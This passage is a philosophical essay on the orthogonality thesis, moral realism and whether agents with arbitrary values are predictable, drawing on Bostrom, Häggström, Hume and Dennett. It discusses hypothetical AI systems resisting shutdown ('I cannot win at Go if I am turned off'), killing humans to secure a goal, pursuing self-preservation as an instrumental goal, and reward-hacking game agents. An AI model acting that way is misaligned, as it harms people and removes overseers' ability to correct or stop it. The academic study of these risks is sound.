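Hume would have rejected step 2, because he thought that beliefs can't move anyone to act without a desire. Bostrom welcomes this support but doesn't want the thesis to depend on it. He suggests that even if some beliefs can motivate on their own, the agent may have other desires strong enough to override them, or it may be extremely intelligent without ever acquiring such beliefs. He also suggests that someone may be able to build a planning system so alien that nothing in it works like a human belief or desire, and give it any goal they like.

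The blog post disputes these arguments. It argues that a moral belief would provide a decisive reason, so it is doubtful that other desires could always override it. But many people believe they ought to give more to charity and don't, so other desires seem to override moral beliefs easily, at least in humans. The post's objection to the alien planner is better, because saying that the planner could be motivated to pursue any goal is close to restating the thesis. I would rely mostly on Bostrom's suggestion about missing beliefs, because an agent needs accurate beliefs about steel and shipping to make paperclips, but it is much less clear that it needs accurate beliefs about what is right.

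Moral realism alone doesn't rule out a highly intelligent agent with arbitrary values. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, argues that a realist would need three things to be true. There must be an objectively true morality, any sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to learn it, and any such agent that learns it must be compelled to act on it. He calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. If it holds, a superintelligent paperclip maximiser (one far more intelligent than any human) would stop maximising paperclips, unless the true morality favoured making them.

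Without the last part, the agent can learn the whole of morality and still act as it did before. Häggström imagines a machine that wants only to win games of Go and correctly works out that killing everyone would break the Ten Commandments. It could accept this and still not care, since the Commandments have nothing to do with winning at Go. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, compares moral truths to theorems, which a human, a machine and an extraterrestrial can all prove. She thinks that if the comparison holds, there is a decent chance that humans and AI systems would end up with the same values. But she also says that recognising an obligation is very different from being unable to break it, since people break moral laws all the time, unlike the laws of physics.

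### Motivational internalism and the amoralist

The last part of the Tall Order is a strong form of motivational internalism. Ordinary internalists claim only that a sincere moral judgement brings some motivation, which may be weak, whereas Häggström needs motivation strong enough to outweigh the agent's other motives.

In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung thinks that internalism wouldn't guarantee that a superintelligence is moral. He grants for the sake of argument that moral realism is true, that a superintelligence could know the moral truths, and that internalism is right that nobody can sincerely judge that they ought to do something without being motivated to do it. He then considers the amoralist, a person who understands moral theory very well and might write excellent papers on it or give good ethical advice, but has no motivation to do what they say is right. Psychopaths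 may be real examples.

Internalists usually accept that there are people like this, but deny that they are making genuine moral judgements. On their view, when the amoralist says "I ought to keep my promise", he is only reporting what other people would call right, or perhaps he hasn't fully grasped the word "ought". If a superintelligence said killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, an internalist could say that it never sincerely judged killing to be wrong. That would affect how we describe the machine, but not what it does.

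A defender of the Tall Order could reply that a superintelligence is better than us at everything, including moral judgement, so it can't be an amoralist. This makes the conclusion true by definition. A machine that is better than us at everything except making sincere moral judgements would then need another name, but it would be just as good at planning. To defeat the orthogonality thesis, the defender would have to show that an agent which never makes sincere moral judgements must also be worse at predicting or planning, and internalism doesn't imply that.

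The ingredients of the Tall Order are fairly popular separately. Dung reports these figures for specialists in metaethics from the 2020 PhilPapers survey, which he calls the largest survey of professional philosophers:

| Question | Accept or lean towards | Accept or lean against | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral realism | 65.35% | 25.88% (anti-realism) | 11.40% |
| Motivational internalism | 41.18% | 44.80% (externalism) | 16.74% |

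Each row adds up to a little more than 100%. If the answers to the two questions were unrelated, about 27% of metaethicists would favour both realism and internalism. The true share is probably lower because, as Dung notes, realists are more likely than others to be externalists. Many internalists also hold only a weaker version, on which a moral judgement motivates people who are psychologically normal or practically rational. A paperclip maximiser may be neither, so this version may not imply that moral judgements would motivate it.

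### Two senses of "intelligence"

The usual argument that AI could wipe out humanity combines the orthogonality thesis with the claim that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of our control. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept both premises but think "intelligence" means something different in each. In the claim about losing control, it means general intelligence like ours, only more of it. In the orthogonality thesis, it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given goal. They compare this to the difference between a general, who has to keep asking what the army should be trying to do and may decide to lose a battle, and a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order.

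Müller and Cannon illustrate the problem with AlphaGo+++, an imaginary, vastly improved version of the Go program AlphaGo. People who worry about AI suppose that it could think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", or that killing all humans would improve its chances. They don't suppose that it would think "some things are more important than me winning at Go". Müller and Cannon find this distinction arbitrary. They see no reason why a machine clever enough to look beyond the board and notice the off switch wouldn't also ask whether winning is worth it.

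Häggström replies that the machine can consider that question but won't answer it the way we would. Greater intelligence helps an agent reject false claims as well as accept true ones, so a cleverer agent is less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. If "more important" means "more conducive to winning at Go", then nothing is more important than winning at Go, and the machine is right to reject the idea that something is. This assumes that the machine's only standard of importance is its own goal, and Häggström acknowledges that moral realism would put that assumption in doubt.

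He argues that the machine would keep its goal because it would judge any new goal by its current one. Suppose something prompts a paperclip maximiser to consider switching to the preservation of ecosystems. It would still compare the two goals by the number of paperclips, and switching would nearly always lead to fewer, so it wouldn't switch. An exception would be if a more powerful AI threatened to smash every paperclip unless the maximiser changed its goal, and promised to maintain 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it did. Changing its goal would then be the way to get more paperclips.

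Humans seem to be a counterexample, because we think about our final goals and sometimes drop them. Dung suggests that our real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise. This seems a stretch, because people give up religions and causes they appeared to value for their own sake. Häggström thinks we are confused about what our final goals are, or may not have any, and so we try out different goals until one fits. When the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why a paperclip maximiser couldn't see that ecosystems matter more, Häggström answered that if it switched for that reason, maximising paperclips was never its final goal.

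Häggström admits that this answer is somewhat circular. If abandoning a goal on reflection shows that the goal was never final, then no change of goal could count as evidence against the thesis. The answer also leaves a practical problem, because an observer who has seen a machine make nothing but paperclips for ten years can't tell from this whether its goal is to make paperclips, or to make them until it finds something better to do.

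Still, Häggström seems right that the argument for AI risk needs only instrumental intelligence. An agent that plans brilliantly and never doubts its goal would be dangerous enough, whether or not we call it generally intelligent. Müller and Cannon consider two ways to repair the argument, and both bear on anti-realism. The first is that any goal is as good as any other, so an agent has nothing to discover by reflecting on its goals. Häggström, who is highly sceptical of moral realism, calls this a straw man, since he argues about ethics almost daily. The second is that the machine might see that its goals are wrong but, like the amoralist, lack the motivation to change them.

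### Could goals come along with the learning?

The arguments so far are about whether a capable agent would reason its way to certain goals, but it might instead pick them up while becoming capable. Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, considers whether machines could become sensitive to ethical concerns, meaning roughly that they would have a reliable capacity to detect ethically relevant features of a situation and respond to them appropriately. In a passage that Dung quotes, he raises the possibility that this capacity and the capacity to respond to evidence have a common root. If so, we might not be able to remove the first from a very intelligent system without badly damaging the second. His evidence includes the cognitive deficits of psychopaths.

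Dung answers that the orthogonality thesis is about intelligence and goals, not intelligence and moral reasoning. A machine could be the world's best moral reasoner and have no interest in doing what is right. This answers anyone who infers good behaviour from good moral reasoning, but I don't think it fully answers Railton, because the capacity he describes includes responding appropriately to what is detected. If learning to notice that someone is in pain normally comes with learning to care about it, then caring is part of what the system learns. Whether that would happen in machines is an empirical question. In people, the two don't always go together, since a skilled torturer also has to be good at noticing pain. And as Dung says, Railton doesn't claim that every possible superintelligence would be moral, only something closer to the claim that they would be moral by default.

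Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, makes a broader argument without relying on moral facts. Living things have to maintain themselves, and natural selection has given them many internal checks that stand in for selection itself. An animal that spits out a bitter berry, for example, can tell that the berry is bad without being poisoned by it. These checks also direct the animal's attention to threats and opportunities, so it mostly ignores everything else. Heylighen concludes that evolved intelligence is value-laden throughout, and that knowledge and values can't be separated as neatly as decision theorists assume.

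He thinks an agent that did separate them would be paralysed. A game of chess has about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns, which gives

$$30^{60} \approx 4 \times 10^{88}$$

possible sequences, too many for any computer to examine. The real world is far worse. An agent therefore needs some way of knowing what is relevant before it starts calculating, and Heylighen thinks that this is what values provide. Large language models, he argues, get theirs from the people whose text they learn from. Asked to design a paperclip factory, such a model would never suggest using human flesh as a raw material, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step.

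The calculation is right, but programs play chess and Go at a superhuman level without examining every sequence of moves. They learn which positions are likely to lead to a win. So an agent does need many small judgements about what deserves attention, but they can all serve one final goal. Heylighen doubts that this would work outside games, where the useful shortcuts vary from one problem to the next. He may be right, but that would show only that a general agent needs a rich set of values of some kind. Those values need not include kindness, since a tapeworm's checks serve its survival just as ours do without making it kind.

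Heylighen's claim about language models depends on how people make them. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett note growing evidence that the more capable models now in use tend to agree better with human moral intuitions. They attribute this largely to deliberate safety training, and say that an equally capable model that never had this training, or had it removed, doesn't show the same agreement. If they are right, human text alone doesn't supply the values he describes.

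### Possible goals and likely goals

Most of this evidence concerns which goals a capable agent is likely to have, whereas the orthogonality thesis concerns which goals it could have. The difference is easier to see with some notation. Let P(*g* | *c*) be the probability that an agent with capability *c* has the final goal *g*. There are then three separate claims:

- *Orthogonality.* For almost any *g*, an agent with high *c* and goal *g* could exist.
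- *Independence.* P(*g* | *c*) = P(*g*), so learning an agent's capability tells us nothing about its goal.
- *Flatness.* P(*g* | *c*) is the same for every *g*, so we have no more reason to expect one goal than another.

Suppose a company builds a thousand very capable machines, and 990 of them have the goals the company intended while ten have bizarre ones. Orthogonality can be true here, since the ten show that capability doesn't prevent bizarre goals. Flatness is false, and an observer who knows what the company intended will guess a machine's goals correctly 99% of the time. Suppose the company then builds a thousand feeble machines, and again 990 turn out as intended. Independence is now true as well, so knowing how capable a machine is doesn't help the observer predict its goals, but she can predict them just as well as before from what she knows about the company.

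Orthogonality doesn't imply that every goal is equally likely, though the two claims are easy to confuse. *Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality* suggests that if nihilism is true, and if this becomes more obvious to more intelligent agents, then a nihilistic agent could do pretty much anything, since nihilism doesn't rationally require any goal. Here "could" refers to what nihilism permits, not to what the agent is likely to do.

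Defenders of the thesis mostly limit themselves to claims about what is possible. Bostrom says in a note that nearly any combination of goal and intelligence is logically possible, but that this doesn't make it easy to give a superintelligence the goal we choose. He also says the thesis doesn't make particular agents unpredictable. Armstrong expects a specific team with specific methods and aims to build the first human-level AI systems, and he thinks this will probably confine their goals to a small part of the possible range. He thinks the thesis is mainly a warning to designers that intelligence won't supply good goals by itself.

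Dung offers some evidence from actual training methods. In standard reinforcement learning, engineers specify a reward and the system learns to collect as much of it as possible. The same methods work for very different rewards, including silly ones. For example, some systems trained on video games have learned to go in circles collecting points forever instead of playing the game properly. Dung takes this as a sign that skill and goals are independent in such systems, but he leaves open whether engineers could produce a wide range of real-world skills with nearly any reward. If only some rewards would work, a system with those skills would be more likely to have some goals than others.

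Ordinary people seem to expect intelligence and morality to be connected. Myers and Everett ran nine studies with 3,895 participants. In two of the pilot studies, people rated an AI system and then read about a breakthrough that had rapidly increased either its intelligence or its morality. Those who read that it had become more intelligent then rated it as more moral too, although nobody had told them that its values had changed. That inference might be right for current chatbots if the companies that build the most capable ones also do the most safety training, but it would fail for a capable system whose makers had done none.

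### What capability alone would let an observer predict

People can accept or reject the orthogonality thesis whichever side they take on moral realism:

| | Accepts orthogonality | Rejects orthogonality |
|---|---|---|
| **Moral realism** | Moral facts exist, but a capable agent may miss them or not care. Dung defends the thesis while granting realism. | Any sufficiently capable agent finds the moral facts and obeys them. This is the Tall Order, which Häggström describes but doubts. |
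| **Moral anti-realism** | There are no moral facts to find, and nothing else ties goals to capability. Häggström is close to this. | Something other than moral facts ties them together, such as the demands of agency (Gewirth's argument, as Kornai uses it) or the way intelligence develops (Heylighen, whose argument doesn't need moral realism). |

An observer who knows only that an agent is extremely capable can't rule out many final goals if she accepts the thesis. She can expect the agent to be good at getting whatever it wants, and perhaps to want a few things, such as resources, that are useful for almost any goal. Her forecast is the same whether she is a moral realist or an anti-realist.

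The Tall Order would let her predict much more, provided she knows what morality requires and knows that the agent is capable enough to have found this out. Nobody has said how capable that is. If she is wrong about ethics, her predictions will be wrong too. Häggström mentions the possibility, which Bostrom has discussed, that the true morality requires only maximising pleasure. A superintelligence that obeyed it might turn all available matter, including us, into whatever arrangement feels the most pleasure per kilogram. An observer who expected it to be kind to humans because it was so intelligent would have been right that it would be moral but wrong about how it would treat us.

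An anti-realist who rejects the thesis on Gewirth's grounds would predict that the agent will respect other agents' freedom and well-being, at least if it notices that doing otherwise is contradictory and cares about avoiding contradiction. On Heylighen's view, capability is a sign that the agent has some values, because it couldn't have become so capable without them. To predict which values, an observer would have to find out how the agent developed, for example whether it evolved in a forest or learned from written texts.

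## If values are arbitrary, is conduct unpredictable?

Step 4 of the argument is that nobody can predict what an agent will do, because its utility function could be anything. David Hume would have agreed with much of what comes before this step, since he thought that reason can't condemn any preference. But he also thought that people's motives and actions go together as regularly as causes and effects do elsewhere in nature.

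### The prisoner and the gaoler

In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, Hume argues that a passion such as anger or thirst can't conflict with reason, because it doesn't represent the world and so can't be false the way a belief can. When a passion rests on a false belief, or someone chooses means that won't get them what they want, he thinks the judgement is at fault, not the passion. This is why he says it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger, or to choose one's own total ruin to spare a stranger some slight discomfort.

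In *Of Liberty and Necessity*, Hume describes a prisoner with no money or influence. The prisoner sees that the gaoler's stubbornness prevents his escape as surely as the walls and bars, and he would rather work on the stone and iron than try to change the gaoler's mind. When the guards lead him to the scaffold, he foresees his death as confidently from their loyalty as from the fall of the axe. He pictures the soldiers refusing to free him, then the executioner's stroke, then the bleeding, and he feels no difference when the chain passes from human choices to physical events.

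On this account, "necessity", even in physics, means only that things of one kind regularly accompany things of another, and that we come to infer one from the other. To predict that his door will stay locked, the prisoner therefore needs to know only that the gaoler is loyal and that loyal gaolers keep doors locked, not whether the gaoler is right to be loyal. Often we can predict what people will do without even knowing who they are. A man who leaves a purse full of gold on the pavement at Charing Cross at noon has no more reason to expect it to be there an hour later than to expect it to float away.

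The two claims are consistent because Hume never treats a preference as likely just because reason permits it. Reason does not forbid people to care only about friendship and the public good. Yet Hume thinks that if a traveller described a nation entirely without avarice, ambition or revenge, we would call the traveller a liar as confidently as if he had reported centaurs.

Hume exaggerates how regular people are. He writes that the same motives always produce the same actions, and he attributes surprising actions to causes we haven't noticed. In his examples, a good-natured man gives a cross answer because he has toothache or hasn't had his dinner, and a peasant can say only that his clock often goes wrong, while a clockmaker finds the speck of dust in it. Looking for a hidden cause is a good policy, but someone who always assumes there is one will never find a counterexample.

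Conduct can have regular causes and still be hard to predict, because hidden causes are of little use to someone making a forecast. Hume compares capricious people to the weather, which he supposes to follow steady principles that are hard to discover. He admits in the earlier work that it is very hard to foresee what people will do when their motives conflict, since the outcome depends on their general character and their mood at the time.

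### Three ways to predict an unfamiliar agent

Hume was thinking of human beings, whom he took to be much alike in every age and country. Bostrom considers a far wider range of agents, including machines that want only to count grains of sand. He still denies that the orthogonality thesis makes it impossible to predict what a particular agent will do, and suggests three ways to go about it:

1. *Design.* If the designers of an agent can give it the goal they intend, and the goal is stable, then the agent will pursue that goal. Someone who knows who is going to build the agent, and what they will want it to do, can predict something about its behaviour before it exists. (Whether designers can actually do this is a separate matter.)
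2. *Inheritance.* If someone creates a digital mind by copying a human brain in fine detail, the copy might have the same motives as the original person. It might keep some of them even after its abilities have become superhuman. Bostrom advises caution here, because the copying or the later improvements could easily corrupt the motives.
3. *Convergent instrumental reasons.* Some things, such as staying in existence, are useful for achieving almost any final goal. An observer may therefore be able to guess some of an agent's instrumental goals while knowing very little about its final ones.

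High capability makes it easier to predict an agent's conduct from what would be useful to it, because a very capable agent is more likely to notice it. It also makes a forecast based on the agent's design more informative, since the agent will be more resourceful in pursuing the goal its designers gave it.

None of the three requires the observer to ask whether the agent's goal is worth having, and asking can be a mistake. Bostrom quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, on old science fiction magazine covers, which sometimes showed a monstrous alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist seems to have thought of her as simply attractive, without asking whether a giant insect would be attracted to her. An observer who thinks that attraction depends on who is looking would ask about the alien instead. If it evolved, the observer might expect it to want food, a comfortable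 temperature and safety for its offspring.

Her forecast is better because she doesn't mistake her own tastes for features of the world. This counts against the view that values become useless for prediction once we regard them as depending on the agent. It doesn't support moral anti-realism, since a moral realist can accept the same explanation of sexual attraction.

### Predicting the end without the steps

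An observer who knows an agent's goal may still have no idea what it will do next. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Belief in Intelligence*, imagines a game between Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, and a lesser grandmaster called Mr G. Yudkowsky isn't a strong enough player to predict either man's moves. He can only look for a good move himself, and he would make the same guess whichever of them was about to play. But because he believes Kasparov is the better player, he expects the game to end in one of the enormous number of positions in which Kasparov has won. This prediction is vague, but a draw or a Kasparov loss would prove it wrong.

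In his other example, a friend is driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict which way the friend will go at each junction, but he is confident that they'll arrive at the airport. He would be just as confident if the friend lived in another part of the city and took a completely different route. He only needs to know that the friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get him there and knows the way.

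Yudkowsky finds it remarkable that anyone can predict the outcome of a process without being able to predict the steps. A commenter called Richard replied that this isn't strange, because every control system works this way. If he sets a room's thermostat to 20°C, he can predict the temperature indefinitely, but not when the heating will come on, since that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. The thermostat keeps the temperature steady by switching the heating on when the room is too cold and off when it is too warm. Richard also predicted that a meeting some readers had arranged for the previous Saturday had taken place, although he had no idea where they had set out from or how they had travelled.

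Another commenter objected that a pinball takes an unpredictable path and still ends up in the hole at the bottom, and asked whether this makes gravity highly intelligent. One answer was that water never climbs a small rise to reach a long slope on the other side. Similarly, if we block the hole in the pinball machine, the ball stops somewhere else. But a driver heading for the airport will go away from it for a while if that is the quickest way round a closed road. So we can use the driver's goal to predict what will happen under a range of obstacles, which we can't do for the ball by treating the hole as its goal.

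The thermostat is a helpful comparison because nobody thinks it has more reason to maintain 20°C than any other temperature. If Richard had set it to 27°C, the room would have been less pleasant, but its temperature would have been just as predictable. The surveyor is predictable in the same way. A neighbour who knows that he wants blue buttons and is good at finding them can predict that he'll own more of them by Christmas, even if she can't say which stalls he will visit.

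Forecasts based on an agent's goal fail if the observer is wrong about the goal. If someone had paid Kasparov to lose a chess game, his skill would have made his defeat more certain, but an observer who didn't know about the payment would have confidently predicted a win. These forecasts also leave out the steps the agent will take, which may be what the observer cares about. Knowing that a driver is heading for the airport doesn't tell a pedestrian whether he will drive down her street.

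### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave a general account of this way of predicting. We could in principle work out when an alarm clock will ring from its physics, which he called taking the physical stance. We usually take what he called the design stance, assuming that the clock works as its makers intended and looking at the time somebody has set. If we pumped the clock full of liquid helium, we could no longer assume that it works as intended, and we would have to go back to the physics.

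People, animals and many machines are too complicated to predict even from their design. Instead, we take what Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, calls the intentional stance. We treat the thing as a rational agent and work out what it ought to believe, given its situation and what it has had a chance to learn, and then what it ought to want. We predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, gives the example of a mouse that can see a cat waiting at one mousehole and cheese at another. We know the mouse will go to the cheese without having studied mice in mazes.

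*The intentional stance* compares a human observer with a Martian who can predict only by physics. The Martian has to calculate the courses of two vehicles over hundreds of metres to predict that one will slow down at a junction and avoid a collision. The human knows nothing about the junction but still correctly predicts that a man who has stopped at a shop for a bottle will drive to the house with it, which would look like magic to anyone without the intentional stance.

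An anti-realist can accept Dennett's method of attributing to an agent the desires it *ought* to have, because the method concerns what the agent probably wants and doesn't require moral facts. The desires he lists are familiar ones: survival, freedom from pain, food, comfort, procreation and entertainment. For creatures on a distant planet, he would start from what they need to survive and reproduce, assuming that natural selection has shaped them.

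The list is a prior that treats some desires as much more probable than others. Dennett says we need a special story before we attribute a bizarre or harmful desire to anyone, just as we need one to explain a false belief. The surveyor's father and his button tin provide such a story. Without it, a stranger who saw the surveyor at the flea market might think he was looking for a cheap coat. The list would not help at all with a machine that counts sand, and an observer would have to learn about its goal some other way, for example from its designers.

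Dennett also explains how a forecast about a chess computer can go wrong. We may not know what information or goals the computer has. Its goals may not determine a single best move. If there is a best move, we may not be good enough to find it, or a flaw in the program may stop the computer from finding it. All of these problems would remain even if winning at chess were objectively valuable.

Some people behave so oddly that we give up on the intentional stance, though we may still be able to predict them. Dennett mentions an asylum attendant managing an obsessively countersuggestive patient, who tends to do the opposite of whatever anyone proposes. The attendant can presumably get the patient to eat by telling him not to, because he has noticed a pattern in the patient's responses, whether or not he finds it reasonable.

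### The man who turns on radios

Warren Quinn's example goes further, because even the person acting sees nothing worth wanting in what he does. *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, by Smithies and Weiss, quotes the 1993 passage, in which Quinn imagines being in a strange state that disposes him to turn on any radio he sees is off. He doesn't do it to hear music, the news or anything else. Quinn thinks this state may help explain why he turns on a particular radio, but that it gives him no reason to do so, not even a weak one.

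Smithies and Weiss agree and add an argument. They assume that the man's behaviour isn't a reflex, since he'd go into a room to turn on a radio but would stay out if he believed the radio was wired to explosives. Suppose he asks himself why he is doing this. He doesn't enjoy it, it doesn't benefit anyone, and he doesn't feel drawn to it. He can discover his disposition only by watching what he does, as anyone else might. They conclude that he has no reason to turn on radios. They also conclude that he has no desire to, because they think that desiring something must involve being disposed to feel drawn to it.

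That conclusion is controversial. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most widely held theory is that only a disposition to act is essential to desire. If Nora is disposed to get herself tea, she wants tea, and any warm feelings about it are just associated effects. On this theory, the man does want to turn on radios. *Defending the motivational theory of desire* (Pineda-Oliva, 2021) also argues that being motivated is enough for having a desire, and replies to the objection from Quinn's example.

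We can predict what the man will do without settling this dispute. If he is heading for a kitchen where the radio is off, he will soon turn it on. If Smithies and Weiss are right, he doesn't want to turn on radios for its own sake or for the sake of anything else, so doing it isn't one of his values, but he is still easier to predict than most people whose reasons we admire.

### Noise and ignorance

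Agents don't always choose what is best by their own lights. The noisy choice rule is a simple model of this, in which an agent is more likely to pick better options but may pick any of them. If option *i* has utility *u<sub>i</sub>*, the probability that the agent picks it is

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{\beta u_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta u_j}}$$

where β measures how reliably it picks the best. If β is 0, the agent picks every option equally often. As β grows, it picks the best one nearly every time. Since the unit of utility is a free choice, β means something only relative to that unit: doubling all the utilities has the same effect as doubling β.

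Suppose an agent chooses among options that yield 10, 6 and 1 paperclips, and its utility is the number of paperclips. With β = 1, the three exponentials are about 22,026, 403 and 2.7. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.982, 0.018 and 0.0001. With β = 0.1, the exponentials are about 2.72, 1.82 and 1.11, which are much closer together, so the agent takes the worst option about a fifth of the time.

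A paperclip-hater has the same utilities with minus signs in front, so it nearly always takes the single paperclip. Now suppose that an observer doesn't know whether she is dealing with a lover or a hater and gives each a probability of one half. She has to average the two forecasts:

| | 10 paperclips | 6 paperclips | 1 paperclip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lover, β = 1 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.0001 |
| Lover, β = 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
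| Hater, β = 1 | 0.0001 | 0.007 | 0.993 |
| Lover or hater at even odds, β = 1 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.50 |

The table shows two sources of uncertainty. In the second row the observer knows exactly what the agent wants, but the agent is unreliable. In the last row the agent is very reliable, but the observer doesn't know what it wants. Even then she can be almost sure that it won't take six paperclips, whereas someone who knew nothing at all would give each option a probability of one third.

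The rule can also leave her guessing when two options have exactly the same utility, because the agent is then equally likely to pick either, however large β is. A chess computer with two equally good moves is hard to predict for this reason.

The formula has no term for whether paperclips are worth wanting. If the three options saved 10, 6 and 1 lives, and the agent's utility were the number of lives saved, the probabilities would be the same. A moral fact in favour of saving lives wouldn't change them unless it changed the agent's utilities or its reliability. So the lack of a justification for wanting paperclips doesn't make the agent harder to predict.

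### Values chosen afresh

An agent could keep the observer from getting better at predicting it, however long she watched, by continually changing its values. Suppose it tosses a fair coin before every choice to determine whether it will love or hate paperclips for that choice. With β = 1, her forecast for its first choice is 0.49, 0.01 and 0.50, the same as when she didn't know whether she was facing a paperclip-lover or a paperclip-hater. Suppose it then takes the ten paperclips. If its values were fixed, this would raise the odds that it loves paperclips from even to about 8,000 to 1, and she would expect it to take the ten again with a probability of about 0.98. But if it is going to toss the coin again, she has learned nothing about its next choice, and her forecast stays the same.

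This agent's values are arbitrary in sense (c), or something close to it, because they change from moment to moment and nothing about their past restrains them. Jean-Paul Sartre has often seemed to describe people this way. In *Being and Nothingness* (1943), he considers a gambler who has sincerely resolved never to gamble again. When the gambler comes near the gaming table, he remembers his resolution but realises with anguish that nothing prevents him from playing. If the resolution is to count for anything, he has to make it again.

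That may be a good description of how it feels to stand at the table, but someone watching might still make a fairly good guess about what he'll do, especially if she knows how often he has given up before. Hume noticed this difference before Sartre. He says that when we act, we often feel we could as easily act differently, but a spectator can usually infer what we'll do from our motives and character. If we do something out of character to prove our freedom, he thinks the desire to prove it is our motive. Sartre would deny that a person's past determines what they do, but the gambler's anguish isn't evidence that gamblers behave without any pattern.

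People as Sartre describes them are less erratic than someone who decides by tossing a coin. In *Being and Nothingness*, a hiker gives in to tiredness, throws down his pack and drops beside it while his companions walk on. Sartre says that the hiker could have kept going, but only by changing a much more general choice about how to live, including how he relates to his own body. Sartre thinks such a change is always possible, but until it happens, a friend who knows the hiker well can predict that he'll also be the first to sit down tomorrow.

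Alasdair MacIntyre criticized this way of thinking about choice. In *After Virtue* (1981), he traces it to Kierkegaard's *Either/Or*, which presents a choice between an ethical life and a life spent pursuing enjoyment. Telling someone who hasn't yet chosen that duty requires the ethical life will move him only if he already gives duty some weight. Reasons for the other life also depend on what he already values. He therefore has to choose his first principles without any criterion. MacIntyre asks how a principle that someone adopts for no reason could have any authority over him. He thinks modern culture encourages people to see themselves this way, as selves that can take up any standpoint because they aren't committed to anything in advance.

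A criterionless choice is arbitrary in sense (a), but it can still be predictable, because a choice made without a reason can have a cause. For example, we might expect a man who grew up among strict Lutherans to pick the ethical life, and we could be right even if he had no argument for it that a pleasure-seeker would accept.

Later in the book, MacIntyre gives quite different reasons why human affairs are unpredictable. Nobody could have predicted the invention of the wheel, because anyone who described it in enough detail would already have invented it. A person who hasn't yet made a decision can't predict what she will decide, or how her decision will affect others. People in conflict try to anticipate each other and have reasons to mislead each other. And trivial accidents can have large effects, as when a commander catches a cold before a battle. All of this would be equally true of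 a society of saints who knew every moral fact. MacIntyre adds that much of social life is predictable, partly because people make timetables and keep to them, as with the surveyor's Saturday bus.

### Concerns that nobody decided to have

Several philosophers have denied that people choose their deepest values, and if they are right, the argument from values chosen afresh fails. Charles Taylor argues against such choice using one of Sartre's own examples. During the German occupation of France, a student asked Sartre whether he should join the Free French in England or stay with his mother, who had lost her other son and lived only for him. Sartre told him that no moral doctrine could settle the question and that he was free to choose.

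In *What Is Human Agency?* (1977), Taylor agrees that the student may have to choose without a rule to guide him, but denies that the student chose to be subject to the two claims. If he had, he could escape the dilemma at any time by deciding that one of them no longer mattered, so it wouldn't be much of a dilemma. Taylor also thinks that someone with no prior sense of what was important might go one way or the other, but this would hardly count as choosing, because he would have no basis for a choice.

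Sartre said that the student couldn't know how strong his love for his mother was until he had acted on it by staying with her. That would make the student hard to predict, even for himself, but it would be because the strength of his motives was unknown, and perhaps also because they were nearly tied. It wouldn't follow that he might do anything, since nobody who knew him would have expected him to volunteer for the German army.

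An anti-realist can agree with all of Taylor's argument, because it doesn't show that the claims on the student are moral facts. She can say that the student loves his mother because of his childhood and hates the occupation because of what it did to his family.

Iris Murdoch thought that philosophers pay too much attention to the moment of choice. In *The Sovereignty of Good* (1970), she describes a mother-in-law who considers her son's wife unpolished and juvenile but always behaves perfectly towards her. Over time, the mother-in-law suspects that she has been snobbish or jealous, makes an effort to look again, and comes to see the younger woman as spontaneous and youthful. Murdoch stipulates that her behaviour stays the same throughout. She couldn't have changed her view by a single decision. Murdoch thinks that this kind of attention goes on all the time and gradually builds up what we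 care about, so that at the crucial moment "most of the business of choosing is already over".

The example also shows a limit on predicting conduct from the outside. Someone watching the mother-in-law would have missed the change, and might then be surprised by what she did in a new situation, such as having to decide which of her relatives to live with. But the surprise would come from not knowing what had gone on in her mind. If Murdoch is right, an observer who did know could often tell what she was going to do before she had consciously decided.

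Harry Frankfurt comes closest to answering the original argument, because he thinks that some of our concerns are unchosen and also need no justification. In *The Reasons of Love* (2004), he says that his children are so valuable to him because he loves them, rather than that he loves them because he noticed their value. If no independent fact requires his love, it would be arbitrary in sense (a). But he can't simply decide to stop loving them, and his love determines much of what he will and won't do.

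Frankfurt calls this kind of constraint volitional necessity. His example in *The Importance of What We Care About* (1982) is Martin Luther's declaration that he could do no other. Luther was physically able to recant, but he couldn't bring himself to. In a later essay, Frankfurt describes a mother who concludes after careful thought that it would be best to give up her child for adoption, and decides to do it. When the time comes, she finds that she can't, because she loves the child. Like the resolution of Sartre's gambler, hers doesn't determine what she does. A friend who knew how much she loved the child might have predicted this even though she didn't.

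These are descriptions of how people seem to be, and none of the three philosophers measured how often deep concerns change. People fall out of love and lose their faith. Frankfurt accepts that what a person cares about can change, and denies only that it is generally up to them. He also argues that nobody can care about something for only a moment, because caring involves guiding one's conduct over time, and a person who cared so briefly would be indistinguishable from someone acting on impulse. If so, the agent that tosses a coin before every choice has a series of impulses rather than a series of different values, and predictions of its choices have to be based on the coin.

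## If a utility function can be fitted to any behaviour, does it predict anything?

The observer who forecast the paperclip-lover's choices already knew its utility function. Usually an observer has to watch what an agent does and look for a utility function that fits. With enough freedom in describing the outcomes, she will always find one, whatever the agent does, so finding one does not rule out any behaviour.

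### What the theorem proves

The standard reason for giving an agent a utility function is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. It concerns preferences between lotteries. A lottery gives each of several outcomes some probability, and a certain outcome counts as a lottery with only one prize. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, sets out the four axioms that the preferences have to satisfy:

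1. *Completeness.* Given any two lotteries X and Y, the agent likes X at least as much as Y, or Y at least as much as X.
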